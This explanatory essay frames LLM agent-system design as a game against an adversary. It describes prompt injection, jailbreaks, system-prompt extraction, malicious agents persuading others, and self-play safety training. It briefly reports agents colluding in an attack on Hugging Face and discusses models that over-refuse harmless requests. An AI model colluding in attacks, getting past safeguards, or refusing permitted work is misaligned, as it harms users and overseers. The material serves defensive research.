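# Designing LLM agent systems as a game between a designer and an adversary

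## The design problem and the game theory it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to generate text. An agent system consists of one or more LLMs that use tools and exchange messages to carry out tasks, along with their prompts, permissions and communication links. Builders usually compare designs by their performance on ordinary tasks. Treating the design as a move in a game makes the test harsher. The designer chooses a system, the adversary chooses the most damaging attack it can carry out, and the designer prefers the system that performs best under such an attack.

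### A travel planner and its weak point

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) includes a travel planner as one of its test environments. The planner reserves restaurants and hotel rooms, buys tickets, checks the weather and sends messages. Several agents share the work. An agent is a language model with a role, written instructions and a set of tools. A tool is a function the model can call to look something up or to act outside the conversation, for instance in a booking system or a mailbox.

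Only the messaging agent in this planner can send messages, but all the agents can talk to each other, so any of them can ask it to send one. In the experiments, one agent at a time became malicious. It continued its normal role while trying to persuade the others to take a harmful action that it could not take itself, and it often succeeded.
Limiting a permission to one agent therefore protects less than it seems to when other agents can persuade that agent to use it.

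If the designer runs this planner on a thousand ordinary trips and nothing goes wrong, that is decent evidence about the next ordinary trip but poor evidence about an adversary, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs in normal use, and an adversary chooses situations deliberately. Suppose some odd wording in a hotel description makes the planner leak the user's card number, and that wording occurs by accident once in ten million descriptions. An adversary who finds the wording will put it in a description on purpose, and the planner will leak the card number every time it reads that description.

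Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, measured this gap in the same travel environment, on a system that already limited which tools each agent could use and applied filters to tools. A judge model rated the safety of each run on a five-point scale. Without an attack, even the five least safe of 25 runs averaged close to the top of the scale. When an attacking model searched for harmful ways to rewrite a single agent's instructions, its five strongest attacks out of 25 averaged close to the bottom. The system therefore had a weakness that a designer would have seen almost no sign of, even by checking the worst of the ordinary runs. Most outsiders can't rewrite an agent's instructions, however, so these scores do not predict how often such a planner would fail in service.

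Outsiders mostly get into an agent system through text. A jailbreak is a prompt altered so that the model's safeguards fail and it follows an instruction it would otherwise refuse. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that an agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, to divert the agent from the user's task. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, so hidden text that moves a booking from one permitted hotel to another is an injection but not a jailbreak.

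Mia and colleagues also warn that an agent system can take unsafe steps and still give a safe final answer. The planner may return a sensible itinerary after sending a passport number to a stranger. Anyone scoring an attack on an agent system therefore has to check the messages and tool calls as well as the final answer.

### Players, moves and payoffs

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that a player tries to maximize. Here the players are the designer and the adversary. The designer chooses an agent system $d$ from the set $D$ of systems that could be built. The adversary chooses an attack $a$ from the attack set $A$, which contains every attack the game allows given the adversary's access and budget. The designer's payoff, $u(d,a)$, might combine how useful the itineraries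 are with how little harm the system does.

A player's best response is the move that gives it the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. For the adversary, this is the attack that works best against the designer's particular system, which may not be the attack that works best on systems in general. Changing the design can therefore change the best response, so a designer who tests only against an earlier attack may not be measuring how the new design performs against the adversary's best response.

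In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A saboteur who wants the travel planner to fail in every possible way is playing something close to a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel out. For example, a thief who wants card numbers has no interest in spoiling the holiday, and may prefer that the trip goes smoothly so that the user notices nothing.

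The following payoffs for three versions of the planner are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. The adversary may also do nothing, so ordinary use counts as one of its moves.

| Design | Ordinary use | Instructions hidden in a web page | Planning agent under hostile control | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter on web pages | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate agent approves each outgoing action | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

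The filter helps against hidden instructions and doesn't make ordinary use worse. But it doesn't change the lowest payoff, because the adversary takes over the planning agent instead. The approving agent makes ordinary use slightly worse but raises the lowest payoff from 1 to 5.

That last column is the worst-case guarantee of each design: whatever attack in the set the adversary picks, the designer's payoff will not fall below this number. For a design $d$ the guarantee is the minimum of $u(d,a)$ over all attacks $a$ in $A$. A designer who wants the best guarantee looks for the design that makes this minimum as large as possible:

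$$\max_{d \in D}\ \min_{a \in A}\ u(d,a)$$

Reading the expression from the inside out, we first find the attack on each design that leaves the designer with the lowest payoff. We then choose the design for which this lowest payoff is highest. That payoff is the maximin value, the most the designer can guarantee whatever the adversary does. In the table, it is 5.

The guarantee still holds if the adversary has fewer attacks than the designer allowed for, since a minimum over part of a set is never lower than the minimum over the whole set. If the adversary has an attack that the designer left out of $A$, the guarantee no longer applies. Because the formula contains only the designer's payoff, the guarantee holds against a thief as well as a saboteur, although it may be needlessly pessimistic against the thief.

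The average payoff is a reasonable alternative to the worst case when the losses are small or the adversary cannot react to the design, but it is a bad guide when the adversary can look for a hole and return to it. In the table, suppose that a share $p$ of runs meets a hostile planning agent and the rest are ordinary. The filter then averages $9 - 8p$ and the approving agent $8 - 3p$, so the filter does better on average when $p$ is below one in five. A designer who believes attacks are rare therefore has a fair argument for the filter, provided that $p$ stays low once the filter is in use. It may not, because $p$ depends partly on how profitable attacks are, and a design with a hole that is easy and profitable to exploit will attract more attacks.

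So far each player has picked a single move, which is called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy chooses at random among several moves with fixed probabilities. Randomness can help a designer with limited resources. Suppose the planner can make only one careful inspection per run, either of outgoing messages or of purchases, and the designer's payoff is 1 if the inspection covers the attack and 0 otherwise. If the designer always inspects the same channel, the adversary will attack through the other, and the payoff will be 0. If the designer inspects messages with probability $p$, an attack through messages yields an expected payoff of $p$ and an attack through purchases yields $1-p$. The designer is guaranteed the smaller of the two, which is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/2$.

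The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the odds, as long as it can't see the draw before it attacks. It is an average over runs, so any single attack may still get through. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, gives patrols and firewall rules as examples of defences that are randomised for the same reason.

### From von Neumann to agent systems

The inspection example is a small case of the minimax theorem, which began this way of thinking. With pure strategies, the designer gets 0 if they must reveal the inspection plan first and 1 if they see the attack first. If both players may randomise and each reveals only the odds, the designer can secure one half in either order. *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (von Neumann, 1928) proved that randomising removes the effect of move order in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. According to *Von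 Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, Émile Borel had posed the problem and communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

Abraham Wald applied the idea to statistics. He dated the connection to his own work of 1945 and set it out in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), including an extension to games in which the players have infinitely many strategies. The statistician chooses a rule for turning observations into decisions, "Nature" chooses the true state of affairs, and the statistician tries to keep the expected loss low. One careful option is the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald recognised that Nature can hardly want to hurt the statistician, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, given that its choice is unknown. Security has a real opponent, so it doesn't need this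 justification. Its difficulty is that an attacker may well study the defence before choosing an attack, whereas Nature chooses without studying the statistician's rule.

That difficulty entered machine learning through spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described a game between a filter and a spammer who alters emails to get past it. Each player has its own gains and costs, so the game is not zero-sum. Each alteration has a cost for the spammer, who also won't change a message so much that it no longer sells anything. The researchers considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, but found that computing one would generally be intractable. Instead, they mainly worked out the spammer's best plan against a filter designed without an adversary in mind, then the filter's best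 reply to that plan. They assumed that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer also knows the filter itself. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to defeat it.

In that exchange the filter moves last, but in practice the spammer often does, since he can test messages against the filter already in service. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled this order as a Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits to a filter and the sender sees it and reacts. They also questioned the zero-sum worst case. A fraudster's wish for profit is not the exact reverse of an email provider's wish for accurate filtering, so a defence built against pure malice can lose performance needlessly.

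Researchers applied the idea to LLM agents in 2025 and 2026. Zhu described the standard security games and versions of them in which language models do the players' reasoning. Nöther and colleagues treated the designer's move as the choice of a whole agent system, including its agents, tools and communication links. They list Brückner and Scheffer among their predecessors.

The formula also applies to agent systems, but the methods for solving it carry over less well. A spam filter can be a list of numerical weights, and for some filters Brückner and Scheffer reduced the whole game to one optimisation problem that standard software can work on. An agent system consists largely of written instructions and permissions, and there is no equation for $u(d,a)$. The designer has to run the system under the attack and have a person or another model score the result. The same attack can succeed on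 one run and fail on the next. Each entry in a table like the one above therefore requires an experiment, and the table has far too many rows and columns to fill in.

A designer who wants to use the approach anyway has to make a series of choices, roughly in this order:

1. What each player can do. For the travel planner, this means deciding which agents, permissions and links are open to change, and whether the adversary can only plant text on a web page or can also take over an agent.
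2. What the payoffs are, including how much usefulness a gain in safety is worth, and whether the adversary's aims are the exact opposite of the designer's.
3. Which solution concept to use, that is, what counts as having solved the game. Much depends on who moves first and what each player sees.
4. What to assume about an adversary whose aims or abilities are unknown, or who does not always find the best response.
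5. How to compute a solution, whether by searching over whole designs or by adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail in its current state.
6. How to test the result against attacks that played no part in the design, or to prove a bound that holds for the entire attack set.

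## Specifying what the designer and the adversary can do

A worst-case guarantee holds only for the set of attacks it considers. Two teams can test the same defence competently and report opposite results because only one of them let the attacker study the defence first. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that disagreements in its field over whether a defence works are often disagreements over the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can affect and what it knows.

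### What the designer can change

The builder of the travel planner can rewrite an agent's role and instructions, move tools between agents, open or close the links between agents, or retrain the model that runs them. Few builders can do all of this. The defender in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) is an application owner who writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user message) and controls the software around the model. This defender can't change the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against indirect prompt injection, allows the defender to change the weights, since many commercial providers now offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples. No designer chooses the web pages and emails the agents will read later, as *Defending against Adaptive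 Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes explicit.

Some researchers let the designer change only one element of the system. In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) fix the roles, prompts, tools and model, and adjust only the links between agents. For each pair of agents, their method learns the probability that one may send messages to the other, then randomly draws a new set of open links before each run. This is a mixed strategy over communication structures, but it is trained on the average score over tasks, not the worst case.

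Links deserve this attention because the same agents can tolerate faults well or badly depending on which of them talk to each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six systems in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, making one agent at a time produce hard-to-detect errors. The systems were built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent oversees others that talk to each other.

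Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages instead of agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*. Their hierarchical systems completed 3.2% of tasks, their sequential systems 3.3% and their flat systems 53.0%. These results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchies are resilient, but the two studies use the labels differently. Zhou and colleagues' flat system is a chain with an extra link that carries the working agent's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision. Their hierarchy has one supervisor that depends on one worker, whereas Huang and colleagues credit their hierarchies' resilience to an overseer that sees several versions of the answer. In both studies, the best structure gave the last agent a second source for the information it needed.

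The 53% figure depends heavily on where the faults struck. Five of the six kinds of fault hit the handoff of evidence, the step that the additional link bypasses. When the request that starts the worker was lost instead, the flat system had almost no advantage, and in three of the five task sets no structure completed any of the matched tasks. An adversary who could choose which message to block would block the request, so in those three task sets the worst case is equally bad for all three designs, even though their averages differ greatly.

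Adding links can also be unsafe. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that resilience to errors generally rises with the number of agents and links, which makes sense when other agents can correct the error. In the travel planner, though, the open links let a malicious agent persuade the messaging agent to send something harmful. To choose a good communication structure, a designer first has to decide whether the attack set contains lost messages, persuasive agents or both.

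### Agents, tools and a graph

Earlier programs that searched automatically for good agent systems represented each system as a Python function, so a design could be any code. Nöther and colleagues found that such code often mixes the definitions of agents and tools, which makes it hard to state what an adversary may attack. Suppose one function asks a model for a plan, trims the reply, and emails the result. An adversary that controls "one agent" might control only the request to the model, or the trimming and emailing as well. Readers could disagree about which, and then the same budget would allow different attacks on different designs.

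An agent system is a triple $(A, T, G)$. $A$ is the set of agents, each with a name, a short description, a system prompt and its assigned tools. $T$ is the set of tools, which are functions. $G$ is the communication graph, in which an edge joins two agents that can contact each other directly. Taking a permission away from an agent changes its entry in $A$, and separating two agents removes an edge from $G$. The triple does not include the model's weights. In the main experiments, every agent in the designed systems ran on the same model, which matters when estimating how many agents are likely to fail at once.

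### What the adversary can reach

The weakest adversary can only type into the chat. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, this adversary is a user who may send any message, switch languages, spread an attempt over several turns and react to refusals. It wins if the model's reply contains the exact secret that the application owner placed in the system prompt. It cannot access tools, stored memory or messages between agents.

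An adversary who can plant text in the data has more options. The attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* can replace selected tool results with ones it has written, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the weights. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treats everything outside the system prompt and the user's own input as untrusted, including memory saved from earlier sessions and the earlier outputs of other agents.

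What planted text can do depends on the system's design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers systems in which one model makes the plan and never sees untrusted content, while a second, quarantined model answers questions about that content. Planted text can then corrupt an answer but cannot reach the planner directly. The paper still assumes the worst case for the answers, in which the adversary chooses how the quarantined model computes them and can use anything the query passed along, including secrets.

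Nöther and colleagues let their adversary control whole agents by overwriting the agents' instructions. They call this strictly stronger than indirect influence and expect a system that survives it to survive weaker attacks too. This is mostly persuasive, because an adversary who writes an agent's instructions can tell it to do whatever a poisoned web page might have told it to do. But three agents may read the same poisoned page, and an adversary limited to one agent cannot reproduce an attack that diverts all three.

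The remaining kind of access is to the links, where an adversary could block, delay, repeat or alter messages without touching any agent. Zhou and colleagues injected faults that were not malicious, but their results show which of these moves would be hardest to notice. When a message arrived readable but incomplete, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, compared with none of the failures when the evidence never arrived. An adversary who controls every link out of the messaging agent can replace all its messages to other agents but can't use its mailbox, so control of links is not simply a stronger form of control over agents.

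### Putting a number on the attack

Nöther and colleagues express the adversary's limit as a distance between the system $d$ that the designer built and the system $d'$ that runs under attack:

$$\text{dist}(d,d') = \begin{cases}\text{number of agents changed} & \text{if } T \text{ and } G \text{ stay the same}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attack set contains every $d'$ with $\text{dist}(d,d') \le \varepsilon$. Tampering with a tool or a link has infinite distance, so it is outside the attack set for any finite budget $\varepsilon$.

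If a planner has six agents and $\varepsilon = 2$, the adversary can choose two agents in $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ ways. "At most two" also allows the six single agents and the empty set, for 22 sets in all, but these seven give the adversary no extra options, since an adversary who controls two agents can leave one or both unchanged. A tester can check all 15 pairs in an afternoon.

The adversary has far more choice in the instructions it writes. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible 100-token instructions for a single agent. Instructions can also be longer than that. Because $\varepsilon$ limits where the adversary can attack but not what it can write, a test that covers all 15 pairs still tries almost none of the possible attacks.

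A fixed $\varepsilon$ also favours large systems. If the designer adds four reviewing agents to the six, an adversary with $\varepsilon = 2$ controls a fifth of the system instead of a third. That may be a real improvement, or the larger system may be just as easy to fool. One remedy is to let $\varepsilon$ grow with the number of agents when comparing designs of different sizes.

### What the adversary knows and how often it can try

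The nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon restated this as "the enemy knows the system". Work on agent security has largely adopted the rule. For example, the attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* knows every technical detail of the defence "except secret credentials". If a planner chooses its inspections at random, the equivalent of the key is the result of the random choice, which is hidden from the adversary.

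A defense is weak if it depends on the adversary not knowing the system prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attacking model extracted every secret hidden in the system prompts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all running with their default safety settings on.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes knowing the defence from being able to practise against it. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows the agent's architecture and its defence. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises its text after seeing what the last attempt did. *AttriGuard* tests against one attacker with neither ability and another with both, who also knows the user's task and sees the defence's feedback. It considers the second attacker unlikely in practice but keeps it as a stress test.

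Small details of a system's behavior can give an attacker feedback. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* distinguishes three attackers: one who sees only the tool calls that the system's monitor allowed, one who can also time the agent's steps, and one who learns which requests the monitor refused, perhaps from an error message. A designer can reduce this feedback by returning the same uninformative error for every refusal.

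The adversary's budget should also include the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a hundred attempts and 99% in five hundred. An attacker who learns from failures should do better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the attacking model had hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude took longer, so a shorter test could have made Claude look safe. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user sees it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

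### Too narrow and too wide

That filter's guarantee covers only messages between the model and the user. On the travel planner, the same filter would not inspect an email from the messaging agent to a stranger. If the attack set contained only replies to the user, the planner would look safe even though such emails go unchecked.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, measured what happens when an adversary does something the designer assumed it would not do. They tested CP-WBFT, an existing method in which agents answer a question, report how confident they are, and give more weight to answers reported with more confidence. The method tolerates wrong answers but implicitly assumes that agents report their confidence honestly. The researchers put one adversary among seven agents and had it claim full confidence every time. With every agent linked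 to every other, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% before the agents shared their answers to 14.3% afterwards. The sample was only 30 questions, and the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, but accuracy also fell on 100 mathematics problems.

Designers who take their attack set from the published literature will inherit its gaps. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% covered attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and 4.7% covered attacks on the agent's actions, such as tool misuse or escape from a sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agent).

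Putting everything into the adversary's set also fails. With $\varepsilon = 6$, the adversary in our example replaces all six agents, so reviewers and approvals provide no protection. Designs then differ only in what their tools permit, and the safest planner is one that can neither pay nor send messages. *AttriGuard* describes a smaller case of this problem. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a list in a file that the adversary can edit, the adversary only has to add an item. A defence that checks for departures from the user's task won't detect the new item, because it is part of the task.

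Well before that extreme, each extra precaution has a downside. If five agents must approve every booking and each independently refuses 5% of good ones, only 77% of good bookings go through. Nöther and colleagues found that designing against two or three controlled agents instead of one generally lowered the quality of the work. The designer therefore has to limit the adversary's assumed access to something short of the extreme. The best limit, which the formula doesn't determine, is the point where further access would cost a real attacker more than the attack is worth.

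### Whether only a few agents fail

A small $\varepsilon$ assumes that most of the agents keep working properly. Distributed computing has studied this assumption for decades under the name of Byzantine faults, in which a faulty machine may do anything at all, including sending different messages to different neighbours. The classical result, associated with Leslie Lamport and his colleagues, is that $n$ machines can be sure of reaching agreement despite $f$ faulty ones only if

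$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

when messages carry no unforgeable signatures. Three machines cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the planning agent should tell the booking agent and the payment agent either "buy" or "wait". The booking agent hears "buy", but the payment agent reports having heard "wait". The booking agent can't tell whether the planner sent two different orders or the payment agent is misreporting one. With a fourth agent there is another report to compare, and a majority can settle it. By this standard six agents can tolerate one traitor, and our example with $\varepsilon = 2$ is one agent short.

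The bound does not transfer directly to language models. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that seven LLM agents, six of them malicious, were more reliable than seven traditional agents, two of them malicious. This does not contradict the bound, because a machine in the classical problem cannot judge whether "buy" is a good order, whereas a language model can work out its own answer to a question and disregard bad advice. The bound also covers every possible behaviour of the traitors, while an experiment tests only the ones the experimenters tried.

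Lee and colleagues use this ability to judge content. In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to $F$ of those that score below its own, starting with the lowest. They limit the adversary locally by allowing each reliable agent at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours, counting agents that are merely error-prone as Byzantine. No answer a reliable agent keeps can then score below every reliable agent's answer. If one did, its author would have to be Byzantine, and so would the authors of the $F$ discarded answers that scored no higher, giving the agent $F+1$ Byzantine neighbours, one more than the limit. On the commonsense questions where the confidence-based method had failed, accuracy with every agent linked stayed at 69.5%.

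But this guarantee is about scores, which come from a language model. An argument that is wrong but convincing to that model will score well with every agent that runs on it. Approvals have the same problem. If three reviewers each miss a harmful request one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and the same wording fools them all, the second and third reviewers add almost no protection, and all three miss it close to one time in ten.

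Agents can also misbehave together without anyone replacing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

A designer can account for shared weaknesses by counting compromised models instead of compromised agents. If six agents run on one model, compromising it compromises all six, but only two if the agents are split evenly across three models. Different models may still share a weakness if their makers trained them on similar data, so even this count can underestimate how many agents will fail together. Limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a spending cap written into the payment tool, still hold when every agent fails at once, as long as the adversary cannot alter the tool.

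## Choosing the payoffs, and whether the game is zero-sum

If the designer's payoff counts only safety, no design can beat a travel planner that refuses every request, because it never leaks a card number. Some training methods produce models that come close to this. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety-trained models. One of them, trained with a method called LifelongSA, gave harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests written to get past safeguards, the lowest rate in the comparison. But it answered only 11.2% of harmless requests written in the same style, whereas an ordinary Llama 3.1 model answered 98.8%.

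### Putting usefulness into the payoff

The simplest fix is to add usefulness to the payoff with a weight. Nöther and colleagues had judge models rate quality $q$ and safety $s$ from one to five, and their designer maximises $q + \eta s$. The weight $\eta$ (eta) is the number of points of quality that one point of safety is worth, and they set it to 1. Their planner for the travel environment scored 4.1 for quality and 3.8 for safety under attack, a total of 7.9. A planner that did nothing would presumably score 1 and 5, a total of 6. Its quality would be 3.1 points lower and its safety 1.2 points higher, so it would have the higher payoff if $\eta$ were above about 2.6.

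Even with $\eta = 1$, the search can end below this mark. When the researchers designed a personal assistant against three hostile agents, it scored 1.5 for quality and 4.2 for safety. The total of 5.7 is less than an assistant that did nothing would get under the same assumption.

A designer who can't name an exchange rate can set a constraint instead and choose, for example, the most useful design among those that score at least 2.5 for safety. This can select designs that no weight $\eta$ would. Suppose one planner scores 5 for quality and 1 for safety, a second scores 2.8 for both, and a third scores 1 for quality and 5 for safety. The first beats the second whenever $\eta$ is below 1.22, and the third beats the second whenever $\eta$ is above 0.82, so the second never wins. Under the constraint the second wins, because the first isn't safe enough and the third is less useful. However,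 safety above the threshold then counts for nothing. A planner that just misses the threshold is also rejected, which is a problem when each score comes from a few noisy runs.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model as both attacker and defender. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Half the original requests are harmful, and the attacker tries to disguise them. The other half are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them look harmful so that the defender refuses.

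A classifier labels whether each request is harmful, whether each reply is harmful, and whether each reply is a refusal. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful request or not refusing a harmless one, and loses $f$ otherwise. The attacker's reward from the exchange is the negative of the defender's.

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
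|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h + f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without a refusal | $h - f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h - f$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $h + f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h - f$ |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | $-h + f$ |

When half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages $h$ per request, and one that always responds correctly averages $h + f$, so blanket refusal lowers the average payoff by $f$. If only one request in ten were harmless, the loss would be a fifth of that, so the share of harmless requests matters as much as the size of the penalty.

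### A safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium. The attacker chooses a prompt $x$, the defender chooses a reply $y$, and a reward model (a model that scores replies) gives the defender $r(x,y)$, a number between $-1$ and 1. An unsafe reply scores $-1$, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker tries to minimise $r$.

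The proof needs only a few steps:

1. A defender that refuses every prompt earns 0 whatever the attacker does.
2. At an equilibrium the defender can't gain by changing its strategy, and refusing everything is one of the changes open to it. Its expected reward at the equilibrium, $v$, is therefore at least 0.
3. The attacker can't gain by changing either. It could send any single prompt $x$ every time, and if the defender's expected reward on that prompt were below $v$, the attacker would gain by doing so. No such prompt can exist, so
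$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \ \ge\ v\ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$
4. If the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, that reply scores at least 0. An unsafe reply would score $-1$, so the reply is safe.

The fourth step fails for a defender that picks its replies at random, as language models usually do. Suppose it gives a perfect reply, worth 1, 60% of the time and an unsafe reply, worth −1, 40% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.2, which satisfies the inequality when $v$ is 0. The defender can't behave this way on a prompt that the equilibrium attacker sends, because it would gain by refusing instead of giving the unsafe replies. On prompts that this attacker never sends, the inequality allows unsafe replies up to half the time. A heavier penalty would lower that limit, to 1% if an unsafe reply were worth −99.

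### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only at an exact equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that it does not show that training reaches one. At an approximate equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, the same steps show that the defender's expected reward never falls below $-2\varepsilon$ on any prompt. But the limit on the attacker's gain must hold over every possible prompt, so $\varepsilon$ may still be large when an attacking model stops improving, because the model may have stopped finding the prompts that would work.

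The third step also requires that the attacker can send any prompt. In training, the attacker has to keep the intent of the original request, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from its starting model. The game is also a single exchange, whereas a real user can keep talking. X-Teaming, an attack that works over several turns, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of harmful requests against the three Qwen models tested after training.

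Liu and colleagues connect the theorem with the training by treating their additional rules as constraints on what each player may choose, and they claim that the theorem then applies unchanged. One of these rules is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. A defender that refuses everything breaks this rule, so the first step of the proof no longer works. The proof would need some other permitted defender that never scores below 0, such as one that refuses only harmful requests. It would then be assuming that this defender can tell every harmful request from every harmless one, which is most of what the training was supposed to achieve.

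The rewards in the table raise a similar difficulty. For a harmless request, a refusal scores $h - f$ and a harmful answer scores $-h + f$, so the refusal scores higher only if $h$ is larger than $f$. If $h$ and $f$ are equal, both responses receive the same score.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a useless system. Suppose that for some prompt $x_0$ no reply scores above 0, perhaps because refusing is the only safe reply. If the attacker always sends $x_0$ and the defender refuses every prompt, neither can gain by changing strategy. The attacker gets 0 whatever prompt it sends, and the defender can't score above 0 on $x_0$. This is a Nash equilibrium, so a system that always refuses meets the theorem's guarantee.

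A reward model that gives some credit for a good safe reply to every prompt would remove this equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues reward "deflection", where the model responds to a harmful request with safe information on a related subject. If a good deflection always scores above 0, a defender that refuses everything can gain by deflecting instead. The equilibrium value $v$ is then above 0, but it is still determined by the prompts where the defender's best possible score is lowest. An attacker free to choose would never send ordinary requests, so a designer who wants good answers to them has to fix their share of the prompts, as the training does.

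### An attacker that profits from gibberish

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker's payoff should not be the exact negative of the defender's. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. The defender should deflect harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. If the attacker gained from any loss to the defender, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues think this would make the attacker's task too easy, so training wouldn't come close to an equilibrium and the defender wouldn't become robust.

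They therefore swap the two rewards. For a harmful request, the defender earns its reward by deflecting and the attacker earns its reward if the defender complies. For a harmless request, the defender earns its reward by complying and the attacker earns its reward if the defender deflects. With simplified scores of 0 and 1, the payoffs for a harmful request look like this:

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | Attacker with swapped rewards |
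|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gets the same payoff for gibberish as for a harmful answer, while the attacker with swapped rewards gets nothing for gibberish. The swap matters only because of replies like gibberish, which fail at both tasks. In the first two rows, the defender's payoff and the swapped payoff add up to 1, so if those were the only possible replies, one player's gain would still be the other's loss.

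How far the objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its classifier labels gibberish. Suppose it labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. Then, with $h = f$, the attacker gets 0 when a harmful request produces gibberish, halfway between its rewards for a refusal and for a harmful answer. When a harmless request produces gibberish, the attacker gets its lowest reward and the defender gets its highest. Gibberish would then be more of a loophole for the defender, since these payoffs don't measure the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues warn that training on the game's rewards alone may lower the quality of conversation, and they mix in training on ordinary requests to prevent this.

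Neither paper isolates the effect of the payoffs. AdvGame's defenders mostly resisted attacks better than Self-RedTeam's, but AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles and a different kind of judge. Even the version closest to Self-RedTeam differs in both the payoffs and the use of separate models. The argument about gibberish is plausible, but the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from changing the payoffs.

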